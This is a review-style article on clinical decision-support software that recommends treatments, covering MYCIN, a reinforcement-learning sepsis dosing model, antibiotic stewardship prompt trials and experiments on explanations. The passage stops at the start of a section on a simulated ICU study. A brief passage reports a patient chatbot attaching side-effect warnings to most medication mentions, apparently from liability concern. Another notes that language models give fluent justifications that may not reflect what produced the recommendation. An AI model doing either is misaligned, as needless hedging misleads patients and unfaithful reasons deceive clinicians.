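# Clinical Software That Recommends Treatments Without Giving Reasons: Prescribing, Trust, Explanation and Responsibility

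## What does it mean for a system to recommend a treatment without reasons?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's care. Much of it only warns, for instance when a new prescription conflicts with an allergy in the patient's record, but some recommends a drug or dose. A recommendation is unexplained if it comes without the reasons for choosing that drug or dose for this patient, so the doctor or nurse has to decide what to do with it without being given those reasons.

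In the 1970s, software was already recommending different drugs from those clinicians chose. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session with MYCIN, an experimental program from Stanford University that advised on antibiotics. The patient was a three-year-old girl with a day of headache and lethargy, a fever of 104°F and signs of meningitis. MYCIN recommended ampicillin and chloramphenicol together against the two suspected bacteria, with both doses calculated from her weight. The user entered carbenicillin alone instead. MYCIN checked that drug for contraindications, found none, and printed a table comparing its regimen with the user's for each bacterium. Carbenicillin ranked third for one and second for the other, and the program advised against it.

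A ranking is a limited reason, since it doesn't explain why carbenicillin came third. But the user could see where the disagreement was and ask further questions. The intensive care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) had less information. In one arm of that experiment, the screen showed recommended doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), with no range around either number. A doctor who would have given half the dose had no stated reason to examine or dispute.

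### Rules that a clinician can read

The difference starts with where the advice comes from. Medical experts supplied MYCIN's knowledge as several hundred if–then rules. Under one rule, if the organism is gram-negative on staining and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the expert believes the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

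Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how rules in this form make explanation fairly easy. The programmers built every rule from a library of about 60 standard components, and each component had an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. It also recorded each consultation as a tree of goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. To explain a step, it looked up the rule in the tree and printed it.

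Users could question MYCIN by typing WHY or HOW. The typescript includes the case of a 34-year-old man with suspected meningitis, a real Stanford patient, though his doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. When the program asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY. MYCIN listed five conditions it had already established, including that the infection was bacterial and that the patient had not had neurosurgery. It then printed that a yes would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and some other organisms. The user typed HOW to ask where one of the five conditions came from, and the program referred to the patient's age, which the user had entered at the second question.

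Readable rules can still be bad. One rule in the same typescript uses the patient's race as evidence about a fungal infection. The printout gives the rule's author, a one-sentence justification and a journal reference, so a clinician who distrusts the inference can see which rule to question and where to check it.

In a 1981 survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions rated highest, at 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14. The demand that a system never make an error in treatment planning scored −0.25, so on average these physicians did not consider perfection a requirement.

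The sample is a reason for some caution. Eighty-five of the 146 respondents had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied to a mailing to Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Interest in computers probably does not account for the ranking, because subgroups of physicians differed in their expectations but not in their demands. The larger limitation is that respondents were saying what they would want from systems that few of them had used.

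### A system that learned its doses from records

A learned model derives its advice from a large set of numbers that an algorithm has fitted to the records of past patients, rather than from a rule that someone wrote. Such models are attractive because of the limits of guidelines. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, point out that most software for treatment advice has drawn on best-practice guidelines, which are broad and fail to account for differences between patients and for the way many variables interact over time.

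Sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure, illustrates the problem. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, but no one has settled how much of each a given patient needs. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn the answer from patient records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for the sequence of choices that leads to the most reward in the end.

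The researchers began with 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and used a random 80% of them to build the model. They divided each patient's record, which covered up to 72 hours, into four-hour steps. Each step held 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar steps, called "patient states". A patient moves from state to state as the illness goes on, until discharge or death.

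The researchers divided each treatment into five dose levels, which together form a grid. The lowest level is no dose, and each of the other four contains a quarter of the doses that patients actually received.

| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) | Intravenous fluid (mL over four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
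| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

Five levels of one and five of the other make 25 possible actions. For every state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times, which keeps the system from recommending treatments doctors almost never gave.

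The reward comes only at the end: +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days, −100 if not. From this the algorithm works out a value for each action *a* in each state *s*:

Q(*s*, *a*) = sum over next states *s′* of T(*s′*, *s*, *a*) × [R(*s′*) + γV(*s′*)]

T is the probability of moving to the next state, R is the reward for reaching it, and V is its value if the best actions follow. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, so survival fourteen steps further off counts for about 87 points instead of 100. The algorithm repeats the calculation, improving its choice of actions each time, until the choices stop changing.

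To illustrate a value, suppose that one dose given in a certain state leads directly to survival for 80% of patients and to death for 20%. Its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Another dose, with 85% survival, has a value of 70, so the system recommends it. For a new patient, the system finds the state whose centre is closest to the current measurements, looks up the dose level with the highest value in that state, and shows the middle dose of that level.

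A doctor who argues for a vasopressor might say that the patient has already had two litres of fluid, that the pressure is still low and that the lungs are filling up. Nothing in the AI Clinician corresponds to such an argument. Its patient states are clusters without clinical names. Even the most obvious reason, "to bring the blood pressure up", is missing from the calculation, because the researchers deliberately rewarded survival and set no blood-pressure target. They had a decent case for this. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, cites trials in which better short-term numbers went along with worse long-term survival. But the choice removes the intermediate goals that clinicians usually give as reasons.

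The 2018 paper called the system's decisions "clinically interpretable". To support this, the researchers trained a second model to predict when each drug would be given, then used it to rank the patient variables by importance. The ranking can reassure a reader that the system depends on sensible measurements, but it covers all patients together and doesn't explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose. The 2019 reply concedes that the method gives no interpretability for an individual patient.

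On the paper's figures, a doctor would often meet advice that differs from their own plan. In a second, much larger set of American records, patients had received close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the suggested fluid dose about 36% of the time. They were on vasopressors 17% of the time, whereas the system would have recommended the drugs 30% of the time. Although the system is restricted to familiar treatments, it does not always follow the majority of doctors. According to the 2019 reply, more than 5% of the training patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had received it. Whether a policy learned this way from old records is sound is a separate and disputed question, and in 2019 the researchers themselves described the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

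### Four ways for reasons to be missing

"The system gives no reasons" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The reasons may exist but not appear on the screen. Nagendran and colleagues showed each doctor the AI Clinician's recommended dose alone for some patients and, for others, the dose with a feature attribution, which scores how much each item of patient data affected the system's output. The software could produce the scores in both cases. If the missing display is the only problem, changing the display fixes it, though the extra information may or may not help.

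A system may also give no reasons because its maker keeps them secret. A company could sell a dosing program that uses a short formula and still treat the formula as a trade secret. A contract or a law might help the clinician in this case, but better design will not. The AI Clinician's makers put their code and database queries on a public website, but this did not give a doctor at the bedside a reason for a particular dose. It therefore helps to distinguish secrecy from complexity.

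A complex system may be fully open to inspection and still not give a reason that a person can use. The AI Clinician is a mild case because its final policy is a table with 750 rows, but the entry in each row sums up thousands of patient histories and all the paths that might follow. A large neural network has no such table. Any explanation short enough to read during a ward round leaves out most of the calculation, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

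In the last situation, the system appears to give reasons. A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, can recommend a drug and add a paragraph of justification that reads like a specialist's letter. The model generates both in the same way, as likely text, and nothing guarantees that the considerations in the paragraph led to the recommendation. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that such fluent outputs give limited insight into where they came from. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. MYCIN's printed rules were faithful almost by construction, because the program printed the same rules it had run. A clinician cannot tell from a language model's text whether the justification is faithful, and an obviously blank space might be safer, since it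 would at least prompt a question.

One product can combine several of these. A commercial assistant might use a model that is too complex to summarise and whose workings the company keeps secret, yet still produce a fluent paragraph on request.

### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

People often use "trust" to mean both a clinician's stated or felt confidence in a system and what the clinician does with its advice, but only the first is trust, and the second is reliance. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely their prescriptions followed the explained advice. Similarly, the 1981 survey is evidence about what physicians asked for, but it cannot show how an explanation would have affected their prescribing.

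Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it does not flag, without adequate checking. A nurse who gives a tenfold overdose because the screen displayed it has shown automation bias, and so has a doctor who misses a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. The opposite failure is to override good advice. An override is any decision not to follow a recommendation or alert. Sivaraman and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that experienced clinicians often dismiss a system's recommendations whatever their quality, while novices rely too much on incorrect ones.

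It is hard to judge whether a treatment recommendation was right. Researchers can check a diagnostic program's reading of an X-ray against a biopsy or a panel of experts, but they have no comparable check for a recommended dose of fluid. The patient may die after the best available choice or recover after a poor one, and no one can observe what a different dose would have done. Experiments on prescribing therefore often first measure how much the advice changed the clinician's decision.

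A common measure is the weight on advice, which is the final dose minus the initial dose, divided by the advised dose minus the initial dose. Suppose a doctor plans to give norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the software recommends 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.16. The weight on advice is (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.6. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 0.10 and 1 if the doctor had moved to 0.20. The measure requires a dose chosen before the advice, which is easy to get in an experiment but rare in hospital records, and it is undefined when the software recommends the dose the doctor already planned. It also doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so the weight would still be 0.6 if 0.20 were a mistake and the software had moved the doctor more than halfway toward it.

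### What kinds of system are around in 2026

Allergy and interaction alerts, dose limits and guideline prompts still work roughly as MYCIN's written rules did, and a hospital can in principle print the rule behind each one. Hospitals also use predictive models. Sivaraman and colleagues name two early-warning systems for sepsis, Sepsis Watch and TREWS, that clinicians had accepted in the hospitals that used them. Both flag patients at risk and leave the choice of treatment to the staff, so a clinician who doubts a flag can ignore it without rejecting a specific drug.

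Systems that learn a treatment policy and recommend a dose are further from routine care. The AI Clinician was still under prospective evaluation in 2023, and researchers still study sepsis dosing in experiments, most recently Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

Language-model assistants are newer. In a narrative review concerned mainly with diagnosis, Baydili and colleagues list their uses as summarising records, answering clinical questions, drafting documentation, pulling evidence together and supporting decisions. They also cover "agentic" systems, which plan several steps, retrieve information and operate other software. They describe all of these as capabilities that increasingly work together, with very unequal evidence behind them. In prescribing, a rule or a dosing model could calculate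 the dose while a language model writes the accompanying text. The clinician would then see a single piece of advice, even though the dose and the reasons given for it came from two different programs.

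## Does advice from software change prescribing in real care?

Most of the evidence comes from software that reminds or warns. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. The trials tested on-screen tools that clinicians, mainly doctors, used while treating real patients. The tools ranged from allergy pop-ups to programs built on clinical prediction rules, and each control group gave usual care without them.

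The tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) of 4.0 to 7.6. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical system raised this to about 45%. Prescribing improved less than any other behaviour in the review, by 4.4 points across 68 trials, compared with 6.8 for ordering tests and 7.1 for documentation.

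Results varied widely around these averages. A quarter of the trials reported gains above 10 points, and one reported a gain of 62. Gains were larger in children's care, in places where doctors had seldom followed the recommendation before, and when doctors could carry out the advice from the prompt itself. Kwan and colleagues adjusted for the first two factors, but the variation between trials hardly changed. They concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely a matter of trial and error.

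The measured benefit to patients was much smaller. Thirty trials reported clinical outcomes such as blood-pressure control, bleeding, readmission or death, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar called current performance disappointing and noted that clinical outcomes had not improved significantly.

A prompt can change prescribing without a detectable effect on patients' health, partly because the expected effect is small. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 patients who take it over the length of a trial. If a prompt leads to 4.4 more patients in every 100 getting the drug, it prevents fewer than one heart attack per 1,000 patients, which few trials could detect. A prompt may also promote a practice that has only a weak link to patients' health, in which case even many extra prescriptions achieve little. Researchers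 cannot tell these two cases apart from prescribing figures alone.

### Antibiotic prompts with a risk estimate

Kwan and colleagues gave the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. They expected many clinicians to ignore it because it serves public health, while the doctor is worried that a very sick patient will get worse. The INSPIRE trials, in American community hospitals, tested a prompt that addressed this worry.

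Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic for pneumonia before the laboratory has identified the cause. Many choose an extended-spectrum drug, which covers resistant bacteria and *Pseudomonas*, in case the patient has either. Few patients have either, and even brief use of these drugs raises a patient's risk of resistant infection and of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotics.

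Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomised 59 hospitals in the HCA chain. The ordering system displayed the prompts in 29 hospitals, while the other 30 continued routine stewardship, the usual efforts to restrain antibiotic use. The trial included 96,451 adults admitted outside intensive care, 44,780 during the 15-month test period and the rest during an earlier baseline period.

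When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug for pneumonia in the first three days, a model estimated the risk that the patient had the bacteria the drug targets, such as MRSA for vancomycin or *Pseudomonas* for cefepime. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt showed the estimate, recommended a standard-spectrum antibiotic and let the doctor order ceftriaxone with one click. The doctor could still go ahead with the original order. In the comparison hospitals, the software recorded the same estimates but showed no prompt.

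The researchers fitted the model to the records of 199,903 pneumonia patients by recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients by their characteristics until the groups differ clearly in risk. The model used more than 50 variables, including past infections, recent antibiotics and laboratory results. It learned only the risk, while an expert panel chose the 10% threshold and people decided what to recommend below it. The AI Clinician, by contrast, learned the dose itself. Doctors using the pneumonia model therefore received a short reason, that the patient probably did not have the bacteria the drug is for. The research team also taught clinicians how the model arrived at its estimates.

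| First three days in hospital | Prompt hospitals, before | Prompt hospitals, during | Comparison hospitals, before | Comparison hospitals, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-spectrum days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days | 613.9 | 428.5 | 633.0 | 615.2 |
| of which vancomycin | 235.4 | 161.4 | 241.4 | 219.1 |
| of which drugs against *Pseudomonas* | 342.4 | 240.1 | 356.7 | 360.7 |
| Patients given any extended-spectrum drug | 50.0% | 38.1% | 51.5% | 50.1% |

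A day of therapy is one drug given on one day, so a patient on two extended-spectrum drugs for three days counts as six days of therapy. Use fell by 30% in the hospitals with prompts and by 3% in the others. After allowing for the background change, Gohil and colleagues estimated the reduction at 28.4% (confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%).

Yet doctors rejected most of the prompts. Prompts appeared for 4,718 patients, and doctors switched 591 of them (12.5%) to a standard-spectrum drug. The larger change was in what doctors chose before seeing a prompt. Doctors in the prompt hospitals first chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the comparison hospitals. At the comparison hospitals' rate, they would have made about 2,150 more such choices, more than three times the number of orders they changed after seeing a prompt.

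Doctors may have changed their first choices because they learned from earlier prompts that resistant infections were rare, as the researchers suggest. They may also have learned this from coaching, which was monthly in the prompt hospitals and quarterly in the others, or from feedback reports on their prescribing, which only the prompt hospitals received. The study's design cannot separate these influences. Gohil and colleagues attribute much of the change to the prompt because use had already dropped within three months, faster than education campaigns usually work. Their argument is reasonable but indirect.

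The trial found no clear harm to patients and no visible benefit. In the prompt hospitals, 6.7% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% in the others, but the confidence interval still allows for a transfer rate up to 21% higher with the prompts. The average stay was 7.1 days in the prompt hospitals and 6.8 in the others, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors later moved 10.8% of patients to stronger drugs in the prompt hospitals and 11.9% in the others, which suggests that the prompts did not leave many patients undertreated. The main reason for using the prompts is to reduce antibiotic resistance, but the trial's outcomes did not include this benefit, which would appear later and partly in other people.

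The result has held up for other infections. In a parallel trial of urinary tract infections in the same 59 hospitals, the reduction was smaller, at 17.4%, and doctors changed 10.3% of the orders that set off a prompt. Later trials covered abdominal and skin infections in 92 hospitals, according to *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*. Shryock (2025), in *Targeted alerts may help doctors choose the right antibiotics*, reported that the prompts improved antibiotic selection by 35% for abdominal infections and 28% for skin infections. According to the NIH Collaboratory's *INSPIRE Sees Sustained Reductions in Use of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025), 65% to 84% of the early reduction lasted for the rest of the hospital stay, so doctors had not just postponed the stronger drugs.

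These results come from one private hospital chain, where 79 of the 138 eligible hospitals declined to take part. Hospitals that volunteer for such a trial may be unusually willing to change.

### When doctors override the advice

Doctors in the pneumonia trial overrode the prompt for 87.5% of the patients concerned, but it is hard to know how many of these overrides were mistakes. Fewer than 2% of the patients whom the model labelled low-risk later had a positive culture for a resistant organism. If the same rate held for the 4,127 patients whose doctors refused the advice, fewer than 83 of them had such a culture.

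The rate may well have been higher in that group, because a doctor who insists on a stronger drug sometimes has information that the model lacks. The model's data came only from HCA hospitals, so the software could rate a patient as low-risk who had spent a month on antibiotics in a hospital outside HCA, even if the doctor had heard about it from the patient's daughter. To judge an override fairly, we have to start with what the doctor knew at the time, which a later culture does not show.

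Override rates also depend on what triggers a warning. If a system warns about every pair of drugs that can interact, doctors will override it often, and many of those overrides will be sensible because the doctor knows about the interaction and is already monitoring the patient. Doctors will probably override few warnings from a system that interrupts only for a likely tenfold overdose, and each of those overrides deserves attention. A hospital would learn little about either system from an average of the two rates.

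Clinicians who are interrupted by too many alerts become less receptive to all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Only 19 of the 129 trials that met Kwan and colleagues' criteria mentioned the problem in their design.

Many studies do not record whether clinicians used the system. A review by Kouri and colleagues (2022), quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, found that clinicians used decision support 34.2% of the time, but only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported a figure. Use does not imply acceptance, since a doctor can read the advice and disagree with it. When a study reports neither use nor acceptance, a disappointing result could mean that doctors rejected the advice or never looked at it.

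### Newer systems

INSPIRE is unusual among studies of machine-learned advice because it measured prescriptions across whole hospitals. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped 140 studies of clinicians working with AI in real and simulated care, published between 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 were about diagnosis and only 26 were about treatment.

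Of the 26 treatment studies, 23 reported positive results, but often on measures only indirectly related to patients' health. Sixteen counted factors such as perceived usefulness, workload or trust as part of effectiveness. Six measured changes in decisions or their safety, but some of these were simulations that estimated how antibiotic use would change under different prescribing rules, without observing actual prescribing.

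Four studies used patients' clinical outcomes. One, a randomised trial of decision support for asthma, tracked flare-ups and disease control. Another evaluated a hospital sepsis system by mortality and by how often an alert led to action. The other two were about coronary imaging and surgical planning, so they have little to do with prescribing. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the number of positive studies as an estimate of how well these systems work.

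Language-model assistants are also used in ordinary clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that provides primary and urgent care around the clock. Penda first used decision trees in its record system to give clinicians reminders for some common conditions. The trees could not cover the variety of problems clinicians face in a day, so Penda tried a language model that gave clinicians feedback.

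That early version brought some qualitative improvements in care. One practical difficulty was getting the assistant to step in at the important decisions without causing alert fatigue, and getting clinicians to want to use it. Penda's quality team then developed and tested AI Consult. Qualitative improvements are weak evidence about prescriptions, but the history explains the appeal of language models, which can comment on conditions that no one has written a rule for.

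### When the patient receives the advice

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. The researchers randomised 12,498 online bookings with 117 doctors. Half of the bookings came with a link to a language-model chatbot, which invited the patient to describe the problem before the visit, which was about a day later on average. The hospital did not give its doctors a chatbot. Patients kept 11,666 of the appointments, and the researchers compared patients of the same doctor who had and had not been offered the chatbot.

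The chatbot was more cautious about medication than about diagnostic tests. It mentioned medication in 58.9% of its replies, although patients had raised it in only 11.4% of exchanges, and it usually added a warning about side effects, contraindications or self-treatment. It gave such warnings with 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. These figures rely on classification by GPT-4o, another language model. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' concern about liability, since a company could face a claim over a drug its model recommended but is unlikely to face one over an unnecessary test. The conversation logs are weaker evidence for this explanation than for the difference itself.

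Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. They wrote prescriptions at 87% of visits by patients without the chatbot, and offering the chatbot lowered that rate by 4.6 percentage points. Part of the drop came from fewer prescriptions for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. The testing rate rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Patients spent less on drugs and a little more on tests, and total spending did not change.

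Only 17% of the patients with a link used it. If the entire effect came through them, the chatbot cut prescribing among its users by 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 percentage points. Unlike the 4.6-point difference, this estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on the other 83%, although the hospital had also sent them a message encouraging them to prepare with the tool. The conversations were also short, with 1,192 exchanges over 956 visits, and a 27-point drop from little more than one exchange per visit would be surprising.

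It is unclear whether patients did better. Those offered the chatbot returned to the hospital within two weeks slightly less often, by 1.2 points, but the estimate is only marginally significant and could mean that they sought less care. In a survey, they reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the missing prescriptions were unnecessary.

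The doctors in this experiment received no recommendation from any software. Any influence on them came through what patients asked for, declined or described. The results fit that account, since the effect was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input and largely absent among those who stressed strict authority. Doctors also did not carry the change over to patients without the chatbot, who had the same results whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it.

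Chatbot advice that reaches a doctor through a patient is an extreme case of an unexplained recommendation. A patient who says she would rather avoid antibiotics may have thought about it for years, or she may be repeating a standard warning that a chatbot gave her the night before. The doctor can ask her, but has no prompt to override or estimate to check.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of benefit

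Acceptance is easy to count because the software can log every response, but the count can be a misleading measure of how much prescribing changes. The doctors in Sichuan had nothing to accept, yet their prescribing changed. In the INSPIRE pneumonia trial, doctors accepted only about one prompt in eight, but use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by more than a quarter.

The share of prompts that doctors accept can fall because a programme is working. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, doctors are about to order an extended-spectrum drug for 355. Every order sets off a prompt, doctors accept a quarter of the prompts, and 266 patients still receive the drug. A year later, doctors have learned from the prompts and order the drug for only 261 patients. These orders come from the most determined doctors or are for the patients who worry them most, so doctors accept only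 one prompt in eight. Only 228 patients now receive the drug, so prescribing has improved even though the acceptance rate has halved.

High acceptance can be just as misleading. If a system recommended whatever doctors usually prescribe, they would accept almost all its advice, but their prescribing would not change. Neither the acceptance rate nor the weight on advice measures whether the advice was right. It is safer to count prescriptions among all eligible patients, whether or not a prompt appeared, as Gohil and colleagues did, and to measure patients' health separately.

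### Testing the reasons themselves

A comparison with usual care cannot show whether giving reasons matters. If hospitals whose software explains its recommendations do better than hospitals without any software, the advice, the interruption, the one-click order or the explanation could have caused the difference. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give both groups the same recommendation and show the reasons to only one.

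None of the trials described here compared the same advice with and without reasons. Kwan and colleagues excluded direct comparisons between designs from their review and called for future research to make them. In INSPIRE, the prompt included the risk estimate, so the trial did not test how doctors would respond to a suggestion of ceftriaxone alone. Comparing a trial that showed reasons with one that did not would help little, because effects vary widely between trials and no one has identified why.

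A trial of reasons in real care would need a lot of patients. Suppose that a bare recommendation changes 12.5% of orders and that adding the reasons raises this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of prompted patients needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.125 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.125)² ≈ 2,970

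The two groups together would need about 5,900 patients, and more if the researchers randomised whole hospitals, since patients in the same hospital tend to receive similar treatment. The 29 hospitals that used the prompt in the pneumonia trial had 4,718 such patients in 15 months. Detecting an effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care would take far more patients. Experiments with written or simulated cases need many fewer participants and let researchers decide in advance whether the advice is good or bad.

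## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

An explanation can persuade clinicians to follow more of a system's advice, whether it is good or bad. It can also help them recognize bad advice. Suppose clinicians follow 80% of a system's good recommendations and 40% of its bad ones. If explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points, clinicians follow more advice but are no better at telling good from bad. If explanations cut the second figure to 20% and leave the first unchanged, clinicians are relying on the system more appropriately.

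To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include bad advice on purpose and show the same advice with and without an explanation. Few experiments on prescribing have done both.

### Good and bad advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) describe one that did in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Doctors often find the right antidepressant by trial and error, and a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four, so there is room for software to help.

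Each clinician worked through 17 short cases based on five invented patients. Every patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a condition that made some of the others unsuitable. For each case, the clinician chose a drug and rated their confidence in the choice. Five cases came without advice. The other twelve came with a list of five drugs and a top recommendation, which was a good choice in eight cases and a poor one in four.

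The researchers wrote this advice themselves, rather than generating it with an algorithm, using ratings from five specialists in psychiatric drugs who had practised for 26 years on average. For each patient, the specialists rated 24 antidepressants as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and each drug's score was its most common rating. Good advice recommended a drug that scored 1, and bad advice recommended one that scored 0. For example, the bad recommendation for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against preferring for such patients. A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

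The advice came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. A placebo explanation was only a statement that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, which did not explain the choice. A feature explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third kind gave relevant rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

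| Explanation shown | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with bad advice | Average over the experiment's mix of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Bad advice lowered this to 0.299 on average, and good advice raised it to 0.384, though that increase could be due to chance. The last column of the table weights good and bad advice two to one, as the experiment did, and every figure in it is close to 0.357. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians missed most of the benefit of the good advice.

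Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when bad advice came with a feature explanation. Jacobs and colleagues found that this was significantly below the score without advice, but that comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the bad advice. Comparing it with the score for the same bad advice without an explanation, 0.298, isolates the effect of the explanation. Each score for bad advice has a margin of error of about 0.05, and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish that the feature explanation lowered the score, though it may have.

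These results show little sign that explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. The rules of thumb came closest, at 0.327, but their margin of error includes both full protection and no protection. Clinicians who saw them were also no less accurate with good advice than those who saw no explanation, so this kind of explanation is worth testing in a larger study.

Every item in a feature explanation can be true of the patient even when the recommendation is wrong. If the explanation lists the patient's insomnia and previous treatment, the clinician learns that the software used sensible information, but not that it gave too little weight to the patient's blood pressure. A rule that warns against certain drugs in patients with high blood pressure would at least direct the clinician to the error.

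The scores measure agreement with five specialists, which is a reasonable but demanding standard. An average of 0.357 is below the score for a "fair" choice, although the typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years. Either ordinary practice differs substantially from the specialists' preferences, or clinicians choose less carefully in an online survey with a $20 gift card as compensation than they would for a real patient.

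### Doses without an agreed answer

The intensive care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, published in 2023, tested whether an explanation gives advice more influence. Eighty-six doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients. They saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a feature attribution. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patient across the four conditions.

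The software's advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. For the vasopressor, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Seeing other doctors' doses moved the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but neither shift was statistically significant. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, including when they had an explanation.

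Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation made no difference. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or a ranked list of variables may have been too basic to add anything. Doctors making one dosing decision after another may have fallen into a habit of using the explanations or ignoring them.

Some of the doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a problem for any system meant to find patterns clinicians miss, because the reasons behind a real discovery may look as strange as the reasons behind a mistake. A doctor who rejects advice whenever its reasons look implausible will avoid some of the system's errors but also lose some of its best suggestions.

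Because no one knows the right dose for these patients, the experiment could not show whether explanations improved the doctors' judgement.

### Would a doctor stop a dangerous dose?

When no correct dose is known, researchers can test clinicians with recommendations that almost any specialist would consider dangerous. The same Imperial College London group did this in a simulated intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then change their doses.

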